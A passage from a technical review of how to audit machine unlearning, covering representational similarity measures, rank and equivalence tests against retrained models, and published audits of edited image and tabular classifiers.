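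The noise ceiling should also be defined differently for an edited model, as the similarity between pairs of retrained models, which Kwon and colleagues use as a realistic upper bound. Neuroscientists use the score of an average RDM because a computational model of the brain is supposed to capture what people have in common. That ceiling is too high for an edited model, which is supposed to resemble one more retrained model, including the kind of individual variation that retrained models have. If ten retrained models' RDMs all correlate at 0.80 with one another, the neuroscientific ceiling runs from 0.88 to 0.91. Another retrained model would still correlate at only about 0.80 with each of them, so a test that required the edited model to reach 0.88 would reject a perfect edit.

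An edited model can score above this ceiling, for instance if the edit removes its individual peculiarities and leaves only what retrained models share. Such a score doesn't suggest leftover target content, so a one-sided test for low scores is reasonable. But an unusually high score is still worth investigating, because the edit may have blurred fine distinctions.

### Why label shuffling tests the wrong hypothesis

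Label shuffling tests whether two models' representations are unrelated. Any two networks that recognise photographs will easily pass as related, including the unedited original and a retrained network. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, the original classifier scored 0.58 against retrained ones on airplane pictures. This is far below the retrained classifiers' 0.80, but probably well above any score from shuffled pictures. If so, 10,000 shuffles would give both scores the smallest possible p-value, about 0.0001.

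Schütt and colleagues call a test against chance a low bar even in brain research. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, all but one of the candidate models were significantly related to the simulated brain data, although several correlated only very weakly with it. Nili and colleagues reject label shuffling for deciding which of two candidates is closer to the reference, because the appropriate null hypothesis is that both are equally related to it.

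*Null calibration*, which Gröger and colleagues propose in their "Aristotelian" revision of an earlier hypothesis about converging networks, turns label shuffling into an adjusted score. Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's inputs $K$ times, add the real score to the shuffled ones, and sort the list. With $K = 200$ and a significance level of 5%, the threshold $\tau$ is the 191st of the 201 values. The calibrated score is

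$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\, 0\right),$$

where $s$ is the original score and $s_{\max}$ is its highest possible value. Scores no higher than the threshold become 0, while a perfect match remains 1.

Calibrating similarity scores against shuffled data corrects the upward bias in CKA when there are few inputs per unit, and it also works for measures without a debiased formula. A second version corrects the bias from searching many pairs of layers for the best match. It applies each shuffle to all layers at once, repeats the search, and compares the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. In simulations, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

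Calibration can change conclusions. Earlier work reported that image and language models become more alike as they improve. After calibration, the correlation between their CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

Null calibration does not show whether an edited model matches a retrained one, however, because it does not measure how much retrained models normally vary. If the threshold were 0.30, the original classifier's 0.58 would become 0.40 and the retrained classifier's 0.80 would become 0.71. The order of the scores would rarely change, since all the classifiers have the same width and process the same pictures, so their thresholds should be similar. Calibration is more useful for comparing layers of different widths or input sets of different sizes. It can also show that a layer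 and set of inputs are uninformative, which is the case if even two retrained models score no higher than they would with the pictures shuffled.

### Comparing the edited model with retrained ones

The relevant null hypothesis is that the edited model is just another draw from the distribution of retrained models. If it is true, the edited model has no special position among them, and an exact test follows from this symmetry:

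1. Put the edited model together with $n$ retrained models that played no part in choosing the measure, layer or inputs.
2. For each of the $n+1$ models, average its similarity to the other $n$.
3. Rank the models by this average, from lowest to highest.
4. Divide the edited model's rank by $n+1$ to get the p-value.

Under the null hypothesis, the edited model is equally likely to have any rank. The averaging must treat all models alike, so each retrained model's average includes its similarity to the edited model.

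With ten retrained models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. Even the unedited original model would not differ significantly from them at the usual 0.05 level, however far below them it scored.

| Retrained models | Smallest possible one-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

With 19 retrained models, the edited model must rank below all of them to reach a p-value of 0.05, so one unusual training run could keep the test from detecting a bad edit. With 39, the edited model can still reach 0.05 if one retrained model ranks lower.

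A test that uses the size of the gap can give smaller p-values, but it needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose ten retrained models' averages have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the edited model's average is 0.74. If such averages follow a normal distribution, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{0.74 - 0.80}{0.02\sqrt{1 + 1/10}} \approx -2.9,$$

which gives a one-sided p-value just under 0.01. However, ten models are too few to check the assumption in the tail of the distribution, where it matters most. The averages also depend on one another, so the result is only approximate.

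A developer who wants to evaluate the unlearning method rather than a single model can instead train several original models from different seeds and edit each one. With five edited and five retrained models, there are 252 ways to divide the ten into two groups of five, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. Repeated edits of a single original would not be enough, because they all share the quirks of that training run. A low p-value would show that the method tends to leave a difference, but the model the developer intends to release could still be better or worse than average.

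Nineteen retraining runs are feasible for the airplane classifier, and perhaps for a language model that learned the target content in fine-tuning. With only one or two counterfactual models from separate pretraining runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2 or 1/3, so it makes more sense to report the individual scores without a significance test.

### Why more inputs cannot replace more training runs

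Testing more pictures reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of pictures, but not the variation between seeds. Suppose a developer uses one retrained model as the reference, scores the edited model and a second retrained model against it, and bootstraps the pictures to test whether the two scores differ. With enough pictures, the difference has a standard error of only 0.001, so anything larger than 0.002 looks significant. But if seeds alone give each score a standard deviation of 0.02, the scores of two perfectly retrained models would differ by more than 0.002 about 94% of the time, so the test would reject nearly every perfect edit. Schütt and colleagues' simulation contains the same mistake with the roles reversed. Here, the test neglects the variation between training runs.

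Bootstrapping doesn't make up for having only a handful of retrained models. Schütt and colleagues point out that if five people's RDMs all correlate positively with a model, every bootstrap sample will have a positive average, so the result of the simplest bootstrap test will be significant at any level. Likewise, if five retrained models all score higher than the edited one, this kind of bootstrap would give a p-value of zero, while the smallest p-value possible with the exact rank test is 1/6.

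Counting pairs of models as separate observations also makes the average score look more precise than it is. Ten retrained models form 45 pairs, but each model belongs to nine of them, so one unusual model may lower nine scores. If the pairs' scores differ only because some models are more typical than others, the true standard error of the average is three times what 45 independent scores would give.

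Treating the similarity scores as independent can make a p-value far too small. Suppose the edited model's ten scores with the retrained models are all lower than the 45 scores among the retrained models. A rank test that treats all 55 scores as independent gives a p-value of about 1 in 29 billion, while the exact test on the same models gives 1 in 11.

Neuroscientists encountered this problem when they measured how similarly people's brains respond to the same film. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, a practical guide, warns that resampling pairs of people increases false positives. It recommends resampling the people instead, then using the scores for the pairs they form and leaving out any pair of one person drawn twice. To compare two groups, it recommends shuffling which group each person belongs to, which moves whole rows and columns of the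 table of pairwise scores. Both methods work for networks, with training runs in place of people.

### "No difference detected" is not "shown to match"

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model of the brain should pass if its internal responses differ from a brain's no more than one brain's differ from another's, and if its behaviour meets the same standard. In one visual area of the macaque brain, models' predictions of neural activity already reach about 90% of the similarity between animals, so the models have less room to improve than a maximum score of 1 would suggest.

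Feather and colleagues use a two-sample test to compare model-to-brain distances with brain-to-brain distances. This kind of reference is right for unlearning too, but their rule for passing is too weak. They say that the model has converged if the test finds no significant difference and a chosen statistic, such as the difference in means, shows no systematic gap. The first condition is easier to meet with less data. With ten retrained models, the exact rank test can never reject at 0.05, so every edit would meet this condition, including one that did nothing. The second condition could help, but they set no limit on how large a gap is acceptable.

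Feather and colleagues acknowledge that limited data can let many models pass, but they consider this a limitation of the datasets rather than the test. They also note that science can only rule models out. This position is reasonable when researchers can collect more data and repeat the test. In a safety check, however, a developer could make the edited model more likely to pass by retraining fewer models for comparison.

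*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. The developer first sets a margin $\delta$, the largest acceptable gap, and then needs enough evidence to reject the null hypothesis that the edited model's true gap is at least $\delta$.

The gap $g$ is the average similarity between retrained models minus the edited model's average similarity to them. Because the pairwise scores depend on one another, its standard error should come from leaving out one retrained model at a time:

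$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(g_{(j)} - \bar g\right)^2},$$

where $g_{(j)}$ is the gap without retrained model $j$ and $\bar g$ is the average of these values. The edited model passes if an upper confidence limit for the gap is below $\delta$.

In the example at the start of this section, the gap is 0.04. If its standard error is 0.01, the one-sided 95% limit with ten retrained models is $0.04 + 1.83 \times 0.01$, or about 0.058. The edited model would pass if the margin were 0.07 but not if it were 0.05. With only three retrained models that vary to the same degree, the limit would rise to about 0.093 and the edited model would not pass with either margin, so having fewer training runs makes this test harder to pass. The calculation assumes approximate normality and covers only the pictures used. Extending the claim to other pictures requires adding their variance.

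The two tests can be combined:

| | Upper limit of the gap below the margin | Upper limit of the gap above the margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Edited model ranks unusually low** | Real but acceptably small difference | Edit has not matched the retrained models |
| **Edited model does not rank unusually low** | Match within the margin | Inconclusive |

A significance test for whether the average gap is exactly zero would not be a good substitute for the rank test. Each retrained model has a slightly different average similarity to the others, so its true gap is not exactly zero, and with enough training runs the test would reject even perfect edits.

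### Justifying the margin

Each similarity measure needs its own margin because the measures use different scales. Variation among the retrained models sets a lower limit on that margin. If their average similarities have a standard deviation of 0.02, a perfect edit could easily have a true gap of 0.03, so a smaller margin would often exclude it.

The upper limit on the margin should come from models known to have learned too much. The gap for the unedited original, 0.22 in Yong and colleagues' experiment, is far too high a limit, because an edit that removed very little could pass with a margin close to it. The graded control models described earlier provide a better limit. Suppose the developer considers it unacceptable for the edited model to retain as much as a network learns from 250 airplane pictures. If networks trained on that many pictures have an average gap of 0.07, the margin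 should be no larger than 0.07, and preferably smaller because that figure is an estimate.

The lower limit is sometimes higher than the upper one. This happened on pictures of the other nine classes, where even the unedited classifier scored within the retrained range. No margin can then both accept perfect edits and exclude the unedited model, so the developer needs a different measure, layer or set of inputs. The developer must also fix the margin before anyone scores the edited model, because almost any result can pass if the margin is chosen afterwards.

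### Testing many layers and measures

A developer who examines four layers with three measures on two sets of inputs runs 24 tests. If the tests were independent, a perfect edit would have a 71% chance of failing at least one at the 0.05 level. Related layers and measures tend to fail together, so the actual chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here each p-value would have to be below about 0.002, and an exact rank test would need 479 retrained models to produce one that small. Nili and colleagues' toolbox instead controls the *false discovery rate* by default, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Controlling this rate suits a search for promising layers, but it doesn't establish that any particular layer differs.

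A better method for this purpose is to combine each model's scores before ranking the models. For each combination of layer, measure and input set, the developer standardizes the models' average similarities by subtracting the mean across all the models, including the edited one, and dividing by the standard deviation. The developer then ranks the models by their lowest standardized value. Because every model's lowest value is found in the same way, the p-value remains exact and 19 retrained models are still enough to reach 0.05. The intersubject correlation guide describes a similar method for brain scans, which compares each result with the distribution of the largest values found by chance anywhere in the brain.

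Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if the developer requires the edited model to pass all of them. The overall conclusion is wrong only if the model passes a test it should fail, and each test limits the probability of that to 5%. This no longer holds if the developer reports only the layers or measures on which the model passed.

If a developer tries many edits and keeps the one with the highest similarity score, part of that score may come from a chance resemblance to the particular retrained models used in the comparison. The developer should therefore test the chosen edit against newly retrained models and on new inputs.

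## What audits of edited classifiers have found

An edited classifier can pass the usual output tests while its features stay about as far from a retrained model's as they were before the edit. Kim et al. and Yong et al. report this for image classifiers, and Cosma and Finke make a similar claim for tabular data. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) find much the same mismatch in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* but do not count it as a failure. The four studies differ in what they remove and in the references they use for comparison.

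| Study | Models | What the edit removes | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | ResNet-50 and two newer networks on ImageNet | 100 to 300 classes | Retrained model, counted as 100% similar to itself |
| Yong and colleagues | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | One class | Ten retrained models with different seeds |
| Cosma and Finke | Small networks on ten tabular datasets | 1%, 5% or 10% of records | Retrained model with the original's seed |
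| Zhao and colleagues | Vision transformers on CIFAR-100 | 3,000 pictures | Retrained model with the original's pretrained weights |

### Closer to the original than to the retrained model

Kim and colleagues ran the largest of these audits. They used nine unlearning methods to remove 100 randomly chosen classes from a ResNet-50, then measured each edited model's CKA with the original and with a model retrained without those classes. All nine edited models were more similar to the original than to the retrained model.

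The table shows five of the nine. *Pseudo-labelling* retrains the network to give each forget-set picture the most likely label among the remaining classes. DUCK moves each forget-set picture's features towards the average of the nearest wrong class. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set. *Output agreement* is calculated from four gaps in accuracy between the edited and retrained models, measured on the forget set, the retain set, and new pictures of each set's classes. It is the product of 1 minus each gap. The value for the original comes from applying the same formula to its published accuracies.

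| Model | Output agreement | CKA with retrained, Office-Home | CUB | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unedited | 0.05 | 89.8% | 82.1% | 81.8% |
| DUCK | 0.96 | 90.7% | 83.2% | 84.9% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.94 | 91.6% | 84.7% | 84.5% |
| SCRUB | 0.80 | 68.9% | 63.8% | 52.8% |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.78 | 87.6% | 79.0% | 79.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 8.3% | 9.8% | 10.2% |

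The headline result could be explained by inherited weights alone, since an edited model starts from the original's weights. A fairer comparison is how similar the original and edited models each are to the retrained model, because the random seed affects both similarities in the same way. By this measure, DUCK and pseudo-labelling brought the network one to three percentage points closer to the retrained model, while the other methods in the table moved it further away. Inherited weights do not explain why even the best edits improved so little on the unedited model.

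It is unclear how much higher these similarity scores could have gone, because Kim and colleagues score the retrained model at 100% against itself, and a second model retrained with a new seed would score lower. If two retrained networks were 92% similar on Office-Home, pseudo-labelling's 91.6% would be close to the highest score one could expect, but if they were 97% similar, pseudo-labelling would have closed only a quarter of the gap.

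The same problem affects the benchmark's combined representation score, which multiplies CKA by one minus the gap in nearest-neighbour accuracy. Kim and colleagues don't report this score for the original model, but it works out to about 0.81 from their figures. Further training on the retain set also scores 0.81, pseudo-labelling 0.84 and DUCK 0.85, so the best edit scores only about 0.04 higher than the unedited model.

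The edits made more difference when Kim and colleagues removed the 300 classes closest to the bird pictures in CUB. The original model's similarity to the retrained model on those pictures was 59.6%, and DUCK raised it to 72.2%. Some methods therefore do move features closer to the retrained model's when the original is less similar to it.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the edits while changing only the last layer, and the output scores were nearly as good. This extends Gao and colleagues' result from CIFAR-10 to a much larger dataset, where good output scores again required almost no change to the features. The fully edited models' features were also very similar to those of the models with only a new last layer. This adds little, because the last-layer models keep the original's features, so the comparison is another way of measuring similarity to the original. Kim and colleagues suggest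 that current unlearning objectives reward the shortcut of changing the last layer while leaving the features mostly intact. Switching to a different form of momentum in the optimiser did not prevent this.

Similar patterns appeared in two newer architectures, ConvNeXt and Swin, but the retrained models used for comparison there are doubtful counterfactuals. Both the original and the retrained models started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset that covers most of the same classes, so the retrained models had probably already learned many of the "forgotten" classes.

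### Outside the range of retrained models

Yong and colleagues supply the missing reference distribution, though only for one class in one small network. Training their ten reference models took less than one GPU-hour. They use them as follows:

1. Draw ten models from the ten at random, with replacement, so that some appear more than once.
2. Calculate a reference interval from the similarities between pairs of the models drawn.
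3. Check whether the edited model's score falls outside that interval.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and record how often the score falls outside.

A rate of at least 95% counts as "detected", a rate of at most 5% as "no signature", and a rate in between as "inconclusive". On airplane pictures, the reference interval for CKA runs from 0.777 to 0.836.

| Model | Accuracy on airplanes | Accuracy on other classes | CKA on airplanes | CKA on other classes |
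|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out retrained | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| POUR-D | 0% | 96.9% | 0.630 | 0.891 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.627 | 0.915 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 84.3% | 0.443 | 0.750 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| UNSIR | 0% | 27.6% | 0.017 | 0.044 |

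All seven edited models fell outside the airplane interval in every resample. That 100% rate overstates the certainty because there were only ten reference models. But the best edit, POUR-D, fell 0.147 below the bottom of an interval only 0.059 wide, so the result hardly depends on the details of the test.

The original network's similarity score is 0.22 below the held-out retrained model's, and the most successful edits closed only 0.02 to 0.05 of that gap. SCRUB, whose accuracies look ideal, ended up less similar to the retrained models than the unedited network was.

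The audit applies the same rule to six measures: CKA on airplanes, CKA on the other nine classes, and four that measure the direction of the change. Of the 42 verdicts on edited models, 40 were "detected" and two were inconclusive, both for POUR-P on the other nine classes.

The held-out retrained model checks for false alarms. It showed no signature on five of the six measures, but the sixth, which compares directions on airplane pictures, was inconclusive, with a rate of 18%. The model's score of 0.956 was near the top of that measure's interval, 0.934 to 0.960, so it probably fell outside in some resamples because it agreed unusually well with the other retrained models. A score above a two-ended interval counts against a model, although such high agreement is no sign of leftover airplane knowledge. One held-out model is too few to estimate how often a perfect edit would fail the audit.

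Yong and colleagues call their verdict one-sided because only a score outside the interval supports a conclusion. A score inside means that this measure found no mismatch on these pictures at this layer, which is weak evidence of a match, since even the unedited original falls inside the interval on the other nine classes. A "detected" verdict does not distinguish leftover knowledge from damage. The model edited with UNSIR has near-zero similarity, but it also lost most of its accuracy on the other classes, so damage is the obvious explanation.

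They repeated parts of the analysis with a ResNet-50, a small vision transformer and two larger datasets, and found a similar pattern. Each comparison used only one retrained model, so they treat these results as qualitative.

### The direction of the mismatch

Yong and colleagues also ask whether an edit moves features the same way that retraining does. For a set of pictures, let $\bar h_o$, $\bar h_u$ and $\bar h_r$ be the average feature vectors of the original, edited and retrained models. Their direction measure is

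$$\cos(\bar h_u - \bar h_o,\; \bar h_r - \bar h_o).$$

A value of 1 means the edit and retraining shifted the average in the same direction. The measure compares raw coordinates, and such a comparison is normally meaningless between models trained from different seeds. But all the classifiers here started from the same weights, pretrained on CIFAR-100, which probably keeps their coordinates roughly aligned.

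If three models are all equally similar to one another, they score 0.5 on this measure, not 0. Suppose the three average vectors have length 1 and every pair has cosine $c$. The dot product of the two differences is $c - c - c + 1 = 1 - c$, and each difference has squared length $2 - 2c$, so their cosine is 1/2 for any $c < 1$. The differences overlap because both subtract the same original model's vector.

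On the nine classes that every model trained on, the held-out retrained model scores 0.543, about what three interchangeable models would give. On airplanes it scores 0.956, so retraining without airplanes shifts their features in a consistent direction. The edited models score between 0.70 and 0.93 on airplanes, which is partial agreement, and between −0.34 and 0.40 on the other classes.

The asymmetry between airplanes and other classes that Yong and colleagues emphasise is not by itself a sign of failure. The difference between the two scores is almost the same for the held-out retrained model (0.413) and POUR-P (0.415). A low score on the other classes could also come from an edit that barely moved them, since a tiny shift can point in any direction. SCRUB, however, shifted their average 4.6 times as far as retraining did. CKA would miss this shift in the average because it centres the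 features.

The last two measures divide CKA into a part along the retraining direction and a part for everything else. Let $v$ be the unit vector along $\bar h_r - \bar h_o$ on airplane pictures. Each feature vector $h$ splits into

$$h^{\parallel} = (h \cdot v)\,v, \qquad h^{\perp} = h - h^{\parallel},$$

and the audit computes CKA separately for each. The parallel part contains one number per picture, so its CKA is simply the squared correlation between the two models' positions along $v$.

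Every edited model matched the retrained ones less well along $v$ than along the others. Yong and colleagues interpret this as a structured residue rather than general noise. But one direction out of 512 could easily match poorly by chance, so they compared $v$ with 100 random directions and with the 45 directions that separate pairs of retrained models.

Only the original model, POUR-P and POUR-D had unusually low similarity along $v$ by both standards while matching unusually well elsewhere. SSD's similarity along $v$ was near the median for random directions, and Amnesiac and UNSIR matched poorly everywhere. There is therefore good evidence of a concentrated mismatch for two of the seven edits, POUR-P and POUR-D. Leftover airplane features are a plausible explanation for both, since the unedited original has the same pattern.

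### Checking individual records

CKA summarises a whole set of inputs, so it is unsuitable for checking whether a company has deleted a single record on request. Cosma and Finke designed RULER for this case. They trained networks with two hidden layers on ten tabular datasets, with ten seeds each, and used four methods to remove a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the records.

Their main measure uses the raw cosine between the edited and retrained models' features for the same record. This requires shared coordinates, so the retrained model starts from the same seed as the original. The average cosine between original and retrained models is then 0.993, compared with 0.431 for retrained models with different seeds. If $s(x)$ is the cosine for record $x$, the *calibrated gap* is

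$$M_2 = \underset{x \in \text{forget set}}{\text{mean}}\, s(x) \;-\; \underset{x \in \text{retain set}}{\text{median}}\, s(x).$$

Subtracting the retain-set value is meant to remove the general mismatch between the two models. A negative gap means the edited model matches the retrained model less well on forgotten records than on retained ones, which Cosma and Finke interpret as leftover memorisation.

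The gap was negative for all four methods at all three fractions, ranging from −0.0008 to −0.0047. In a statistical model that allows for differences between datasets, it was significant in 10 of the 12 combinations of method and fraction, all except gradient ascent at 1% and 5%. A fifth method, which trains the network to imitate a randomly initialised one on the forget set, also left significant gaps at all three fractions.

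The formula compares a mean with a median, which may account for most of the effect. Suppose that in both sets, 90% of records have a cosine of 0.999 and the other 10% have a cosine of 0.989. The edited model matches the two sets equally well, but the mean is 0.998 and the median is 0.999, so $M_2$ is −0.001, which is as large as several of the gaps in the study.

Cosma and Finke report that, on a simpler test that pools all 100 runs for each combination, replacing the median with a mean reduces the number of significant results from 12 to 3 and changes the sign of five gaps. They prefer the median because a tail of poorly matched retained records lowers the mean, but the forget set can also have such a tail, which its mean includes. The three results that remain significant are NegGrad+ at 1%, further training at 10%, and SCRUB at 10%. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set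 with ordinary training on the retain set.

In a check using independently retrained models, the gap values centred near zero. But those models had different seeds, so their cosines were much lower and may not have had the same long tail. A closer check would keep the same edited and retrained models and replace the forget set with a random group of retained records. If the gap were still about −0.001, the formula would be producing it.

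The result also depends on how the networks were trained. The main experiments used the whole dataset at every training step, which is rare in practice. With ordinary mini-batches, the gap became positive for three of the four methods. Cosma and Finke conclude that the same-seed comparison no longer works in that setting.

RULER's other main measure, $M_4$, needs no retrained model. For each forgotten record, it computes the cosine similarity to the closest retained record in the edited model's representations. It then ranks this value among the same values for retained records, each compared with its own nearest neighbour. A forgotten record that is about as close to its neighbour as retained records typically are to theirs should rank near the middle, at 0.50. Cosma and Finke interpret a higher rank as memorisation and a lower one as a sign that the edit pushed the record too far away.

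The average ranks in the main experiment were between 0.506 and 0.538, and none differed significantly from 0.50. Differences between datasets accounted for 89% of the variance. Within a dataset, the retrained and edited models had similar ranks, so a departure from 0.50 mostly reflects the data. The retrained model's own rank, when available, would be a better target than 0.50.

A ResNet-18 trained only to predict gender from photographs of faces gave an average rank of 0.94 to all the pictures of the people chosen for removal, when those pictures made up 1% of the data. After the edits, the ranks were between 0.24 and 0.91. Cosma and Finke take the high starting value as evidence that the network had memorised identities. But they give no rank for a network retrained without those people, so the value could also come from the particular faces chosen.

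They describe the tabular gaps as small and show no way to exploit them through a classifier's outputs. These experiments are a reasonable first attempt at a per-record measure, which is still needed, but they provide much weaker evidence of incomplete unlearning than the class-removal studies do.

### Whether the edited model has to match inside

Zhao and colleagues compared unlearning methods across several families of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Their main score uses the accuracy gaps between the edited and retrained models on the forget set, the retain set and test pictures. It subtracts each gap from 1 and multiplies the three results. For a small Swin transformer on CIFAR-100, the unedited model scored 0.67. A version of NegGrad+ that handles easily and heavily memorised pictures separately raised the score to 0.98.

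Zhao and colleagues computed centered kernel alignment (CKA) layer by layer for models edited with NegGrad+ and by further training on the retain set. Early layers were nearly the same in the original, edited and retrained models, and most of the change was in the last blocks. The edited models were not necessarily closer to the retrained model than the original was. They conclude that successful unlearning does not require a model to follow the same internal path as retraining.

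Zhao and colleagues' result is close to that of Kim and colleagues, but they interpret it the opposite way. They define success by accuracy and membership inference, so an edit can succeed by their definition whatever happens to the features. Their result shows that an edit can meet this definition and still fail a standard based on features. It does not show that the mismatch in features is harmless, because they did not test whether anyone could recover the removed information from the edited models.

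The setup also limits how much the features are likely to differ between the original and retrained models. Both start from the same ImageNet weights, and the forget set is 3,000 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training pictures rather than a whole class. The retrained model therefore learns every class and differs from the original mainly in its fit to particular pictures. Without several retrained models, it is also unclear whether the CKA scores differ by more than the variation between seeds.

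### Methods built around representations

If matching features is the goal, a natural next step is to build unlearning methods that edit them directly. Le and colleagues do this in POUR, which starts from the tendency of a trained classifier's features to cluster by class. In the ideal case, the class averages point in directions that are as far apart as possible, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two of $C$ classes. If $w$ is the output head's weight vector for airplanes, POUR-P multiplies every feature vector by

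$$P = I - \frac{ww^\top}{\|w\|^2},$$

which removes the component along $w$. In the ideal case, this keeps the remaining classes evenly spread. With ten classes, every cosine is −1/9. After the projection, the dot product of two remaining class vectors is $-1/9 - 1/81 = -10/81$ and their squared length is 80/81, so the new cosine is −1/8, exactly right for nine classes.

POUR-P leaves the earlier layers alone. POUR-D goes further by training the feature extractor itself to produce the projected features on forget-set pictures.

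Le and colleagues call the method provably optimal, but their proof covers only how well the remaining classes can be told apart under these idealised conditions, not whether the result matches a retrained model. The projection sends ideal airplane features to zero, so the network gives all the other classes equal probability. A network that never learned the class would be more likely to place an airplane near birds or ships. This difference may partly explain why both versions fell well short of the retrained range in Yong and colleagues' audit, even though they had the highest airplane similarity of the seven edits.

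POUR's own measure, the *Representation Unlearning Score*, is the harmonic mean of the forgetting and retain-set components described earlier, so a method has to do well on both. In Yong and colleagues' results, which use a retrained model as the reference, the scores fall in a sensible order: 0.86 for the held-out retrained model, 0.74 for POUR-P and 0.71 for the unedited original.

The version of the score that doesn't use a retrained model rises with distance from the original model, so it can rank a damaging edit above retraining. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, a typical retrained network would score only about 0.58, while an edit that replaced the airplane features with noise and changed nothing else would score nearly 1.

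Kim and colleagues also suggest measuring similarity to the original model when there is no retrained model, but one of their experiments shows how this can mislead. They added increasing amounts of random noise during unlearning. Once the noise was strong enough, similarity to the original collapsed, but so did similarity to the retrained model and nearest-neighbour accuracy on new datasets.

### When the score becomes the target

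Even a score based on a retrained model becomes less informative once developers use it to design or tune an edit. In the simplified case from the section on dominant directions, CKA is 0.71 when the shared direction and the target direction have equal variance. Doubling the activations along the shared direction quadruples its variance and raises CKA to 0.97, but the target content remains as easy to read as before. The next layer can undo the doubling, so accuracy need not fall. If a method is trained to increase CKA, amplifying the shared direction could be much easier than removing the content.

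None of the audits reports an edit that did this, but a milder form of selection is already common. Kim and colleagues chose the number of training epochs for the random-class edits partly by the benchmark's overall score, which includes CKA with the retrained model, and reused those settings when they removed related classes. The published similarities are therefore somewhat favourable to the methods, yet even with this advantage the gains over the unedited model were small. Kim and colleagues also warn that future methods could overfit to the benchmark without truly forgetting.

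Yong and colleagues cite *Erase at the Core* (2026), which shares two authors with Kim and colleagues' benchmark, both as a method that works directly on representations and as an example of evaluation with representation measures. Such methods need testing by people who did not develop them, with measures that were not used to design them. POUR has had one such test, in Yong and colleagues' audit. POUR-P came second of seven on airplane similarity, but a linear probe recovered the airplane label more accurately from its features than from those of any other edited model.

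### Findings that recur

Three of the studies tested SCRUB, and its success in one setting did not carry over to the others. On CIFAR-10, it made the model forget airplanes completely while keeping 99% accuracy on the other classes. On ImageNet, accuracy on the remaining classes fell to 67% after SCRUB removed 100 random classes and to 0.1% after it removed the 100 closest to Office-Home. In Yong and colleagues' test with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, SCRUB failed at the output level too, and the network still recognised 68% of the pictures it was supposed to forget. In both class-removal audits, however, SCRUB left the features less similar to a retrained model's than before the edit.

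An edited classifier can score well on its outputs without its features matching a retrained model's. This is the most broadly supported finding, and it holds across several architectures and datasets. Yong and colleagues used ten retrained models to rule out seed variation as the explanation, in the only setting where anyone has checked. Both class-removal audits found that even the best edits usually left features only slightly closer to a retrained model's than the unedited model's features were.

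Claims about the shape of the mismatch have less support, because they come from one research group and hold clearly for only some methods. Claims about traces of individual records are weaker still, because they depend heavily on the choice of baseline. None of the four studies tests a language model that generates text. The closest is RULER's experiment with a model that fills in missing words in clinical notes, where $M_4$ detected little sign of memorisation even before unlearning.

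## Whether the score predicts knowledge that can be recovered

A developer who removes hazardous biology knowledge from a language model mainly needs to know whether someone could recover it. A similarity score doesn't measure this, but two other tests come closer. A linear probe tests whether the information can still be read from a layer's activations. A *relearning test* briefly retrains the model on a little target content and measures how quickly the lost ability returns. The three methods often give conflicting results on the few edited classifiers tested with all of them.

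### What a high score guarantees about one readout

CKA has an exact meaning in terms of readable information, but only as an average. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, start by giving each of the $n$ inputs a target value, such as +1 for an airliner and −1 for a propeller plane. These values form a list $z$. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a layer's units, $Xw$, whose weights should follow the target without growing large:

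$$\max_w\; \frac{1}{n} z^\top X w - \frac{b}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The best weights are $X^\top z/(bn)$, so the readout is proportional to $Kz$, where $K = XX^\top$ as before. The other model's readout is proportional to $Lz$, with $L = YY^\top$. The dot product $z^\top K L z$ measures how well the two readouts agree on this target.

If the target values are random, uncorrelated and of variance 1, the average agreement is the trace of $KL$, which is the numerator of linear CKA. Dividing by the typical size of each model's own readouts gives CKA. CCA has the same form, but it penalizes the size of the readout's output instead of the size of its weights, so low-variance directions count as much as high-variance ones.

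In the four-input example, the target $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ is the content the edit should have removed. The unedited original's readout for this target is $(4, -4, 4, -4)$, which separates the inputs perfectly, while the counterfactual model's readout is zero on every input. The agreement between the two readouts is therefore zero for this target, but the CKA, which is the average agreement across targets, is 0.994.

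The same algebra shows how much a given score leaves open. If $K$ and $L$ are scaled to Frobenius norm 1, then for any target of length 1 the two readouts differ by at most

$$\|(K-L)z\| \le \|K-L\|_F = \sqrt{2-2\,\text{CKA}}.$$

A principal component of one model can therefore be absent from the other if its squared variance is no more than a fraction $2 - 2\,\text{CKA}$ of the sum of squared variances over all components. At a CKA of 0.994, this limit is 1.2%, and the target content's share in the example is just within it. At 0.80, the score between Yong and colleagues' retrained classifiers, the limit is 40%, so a passing score at that level guarantees almost nothing about a particular readout.

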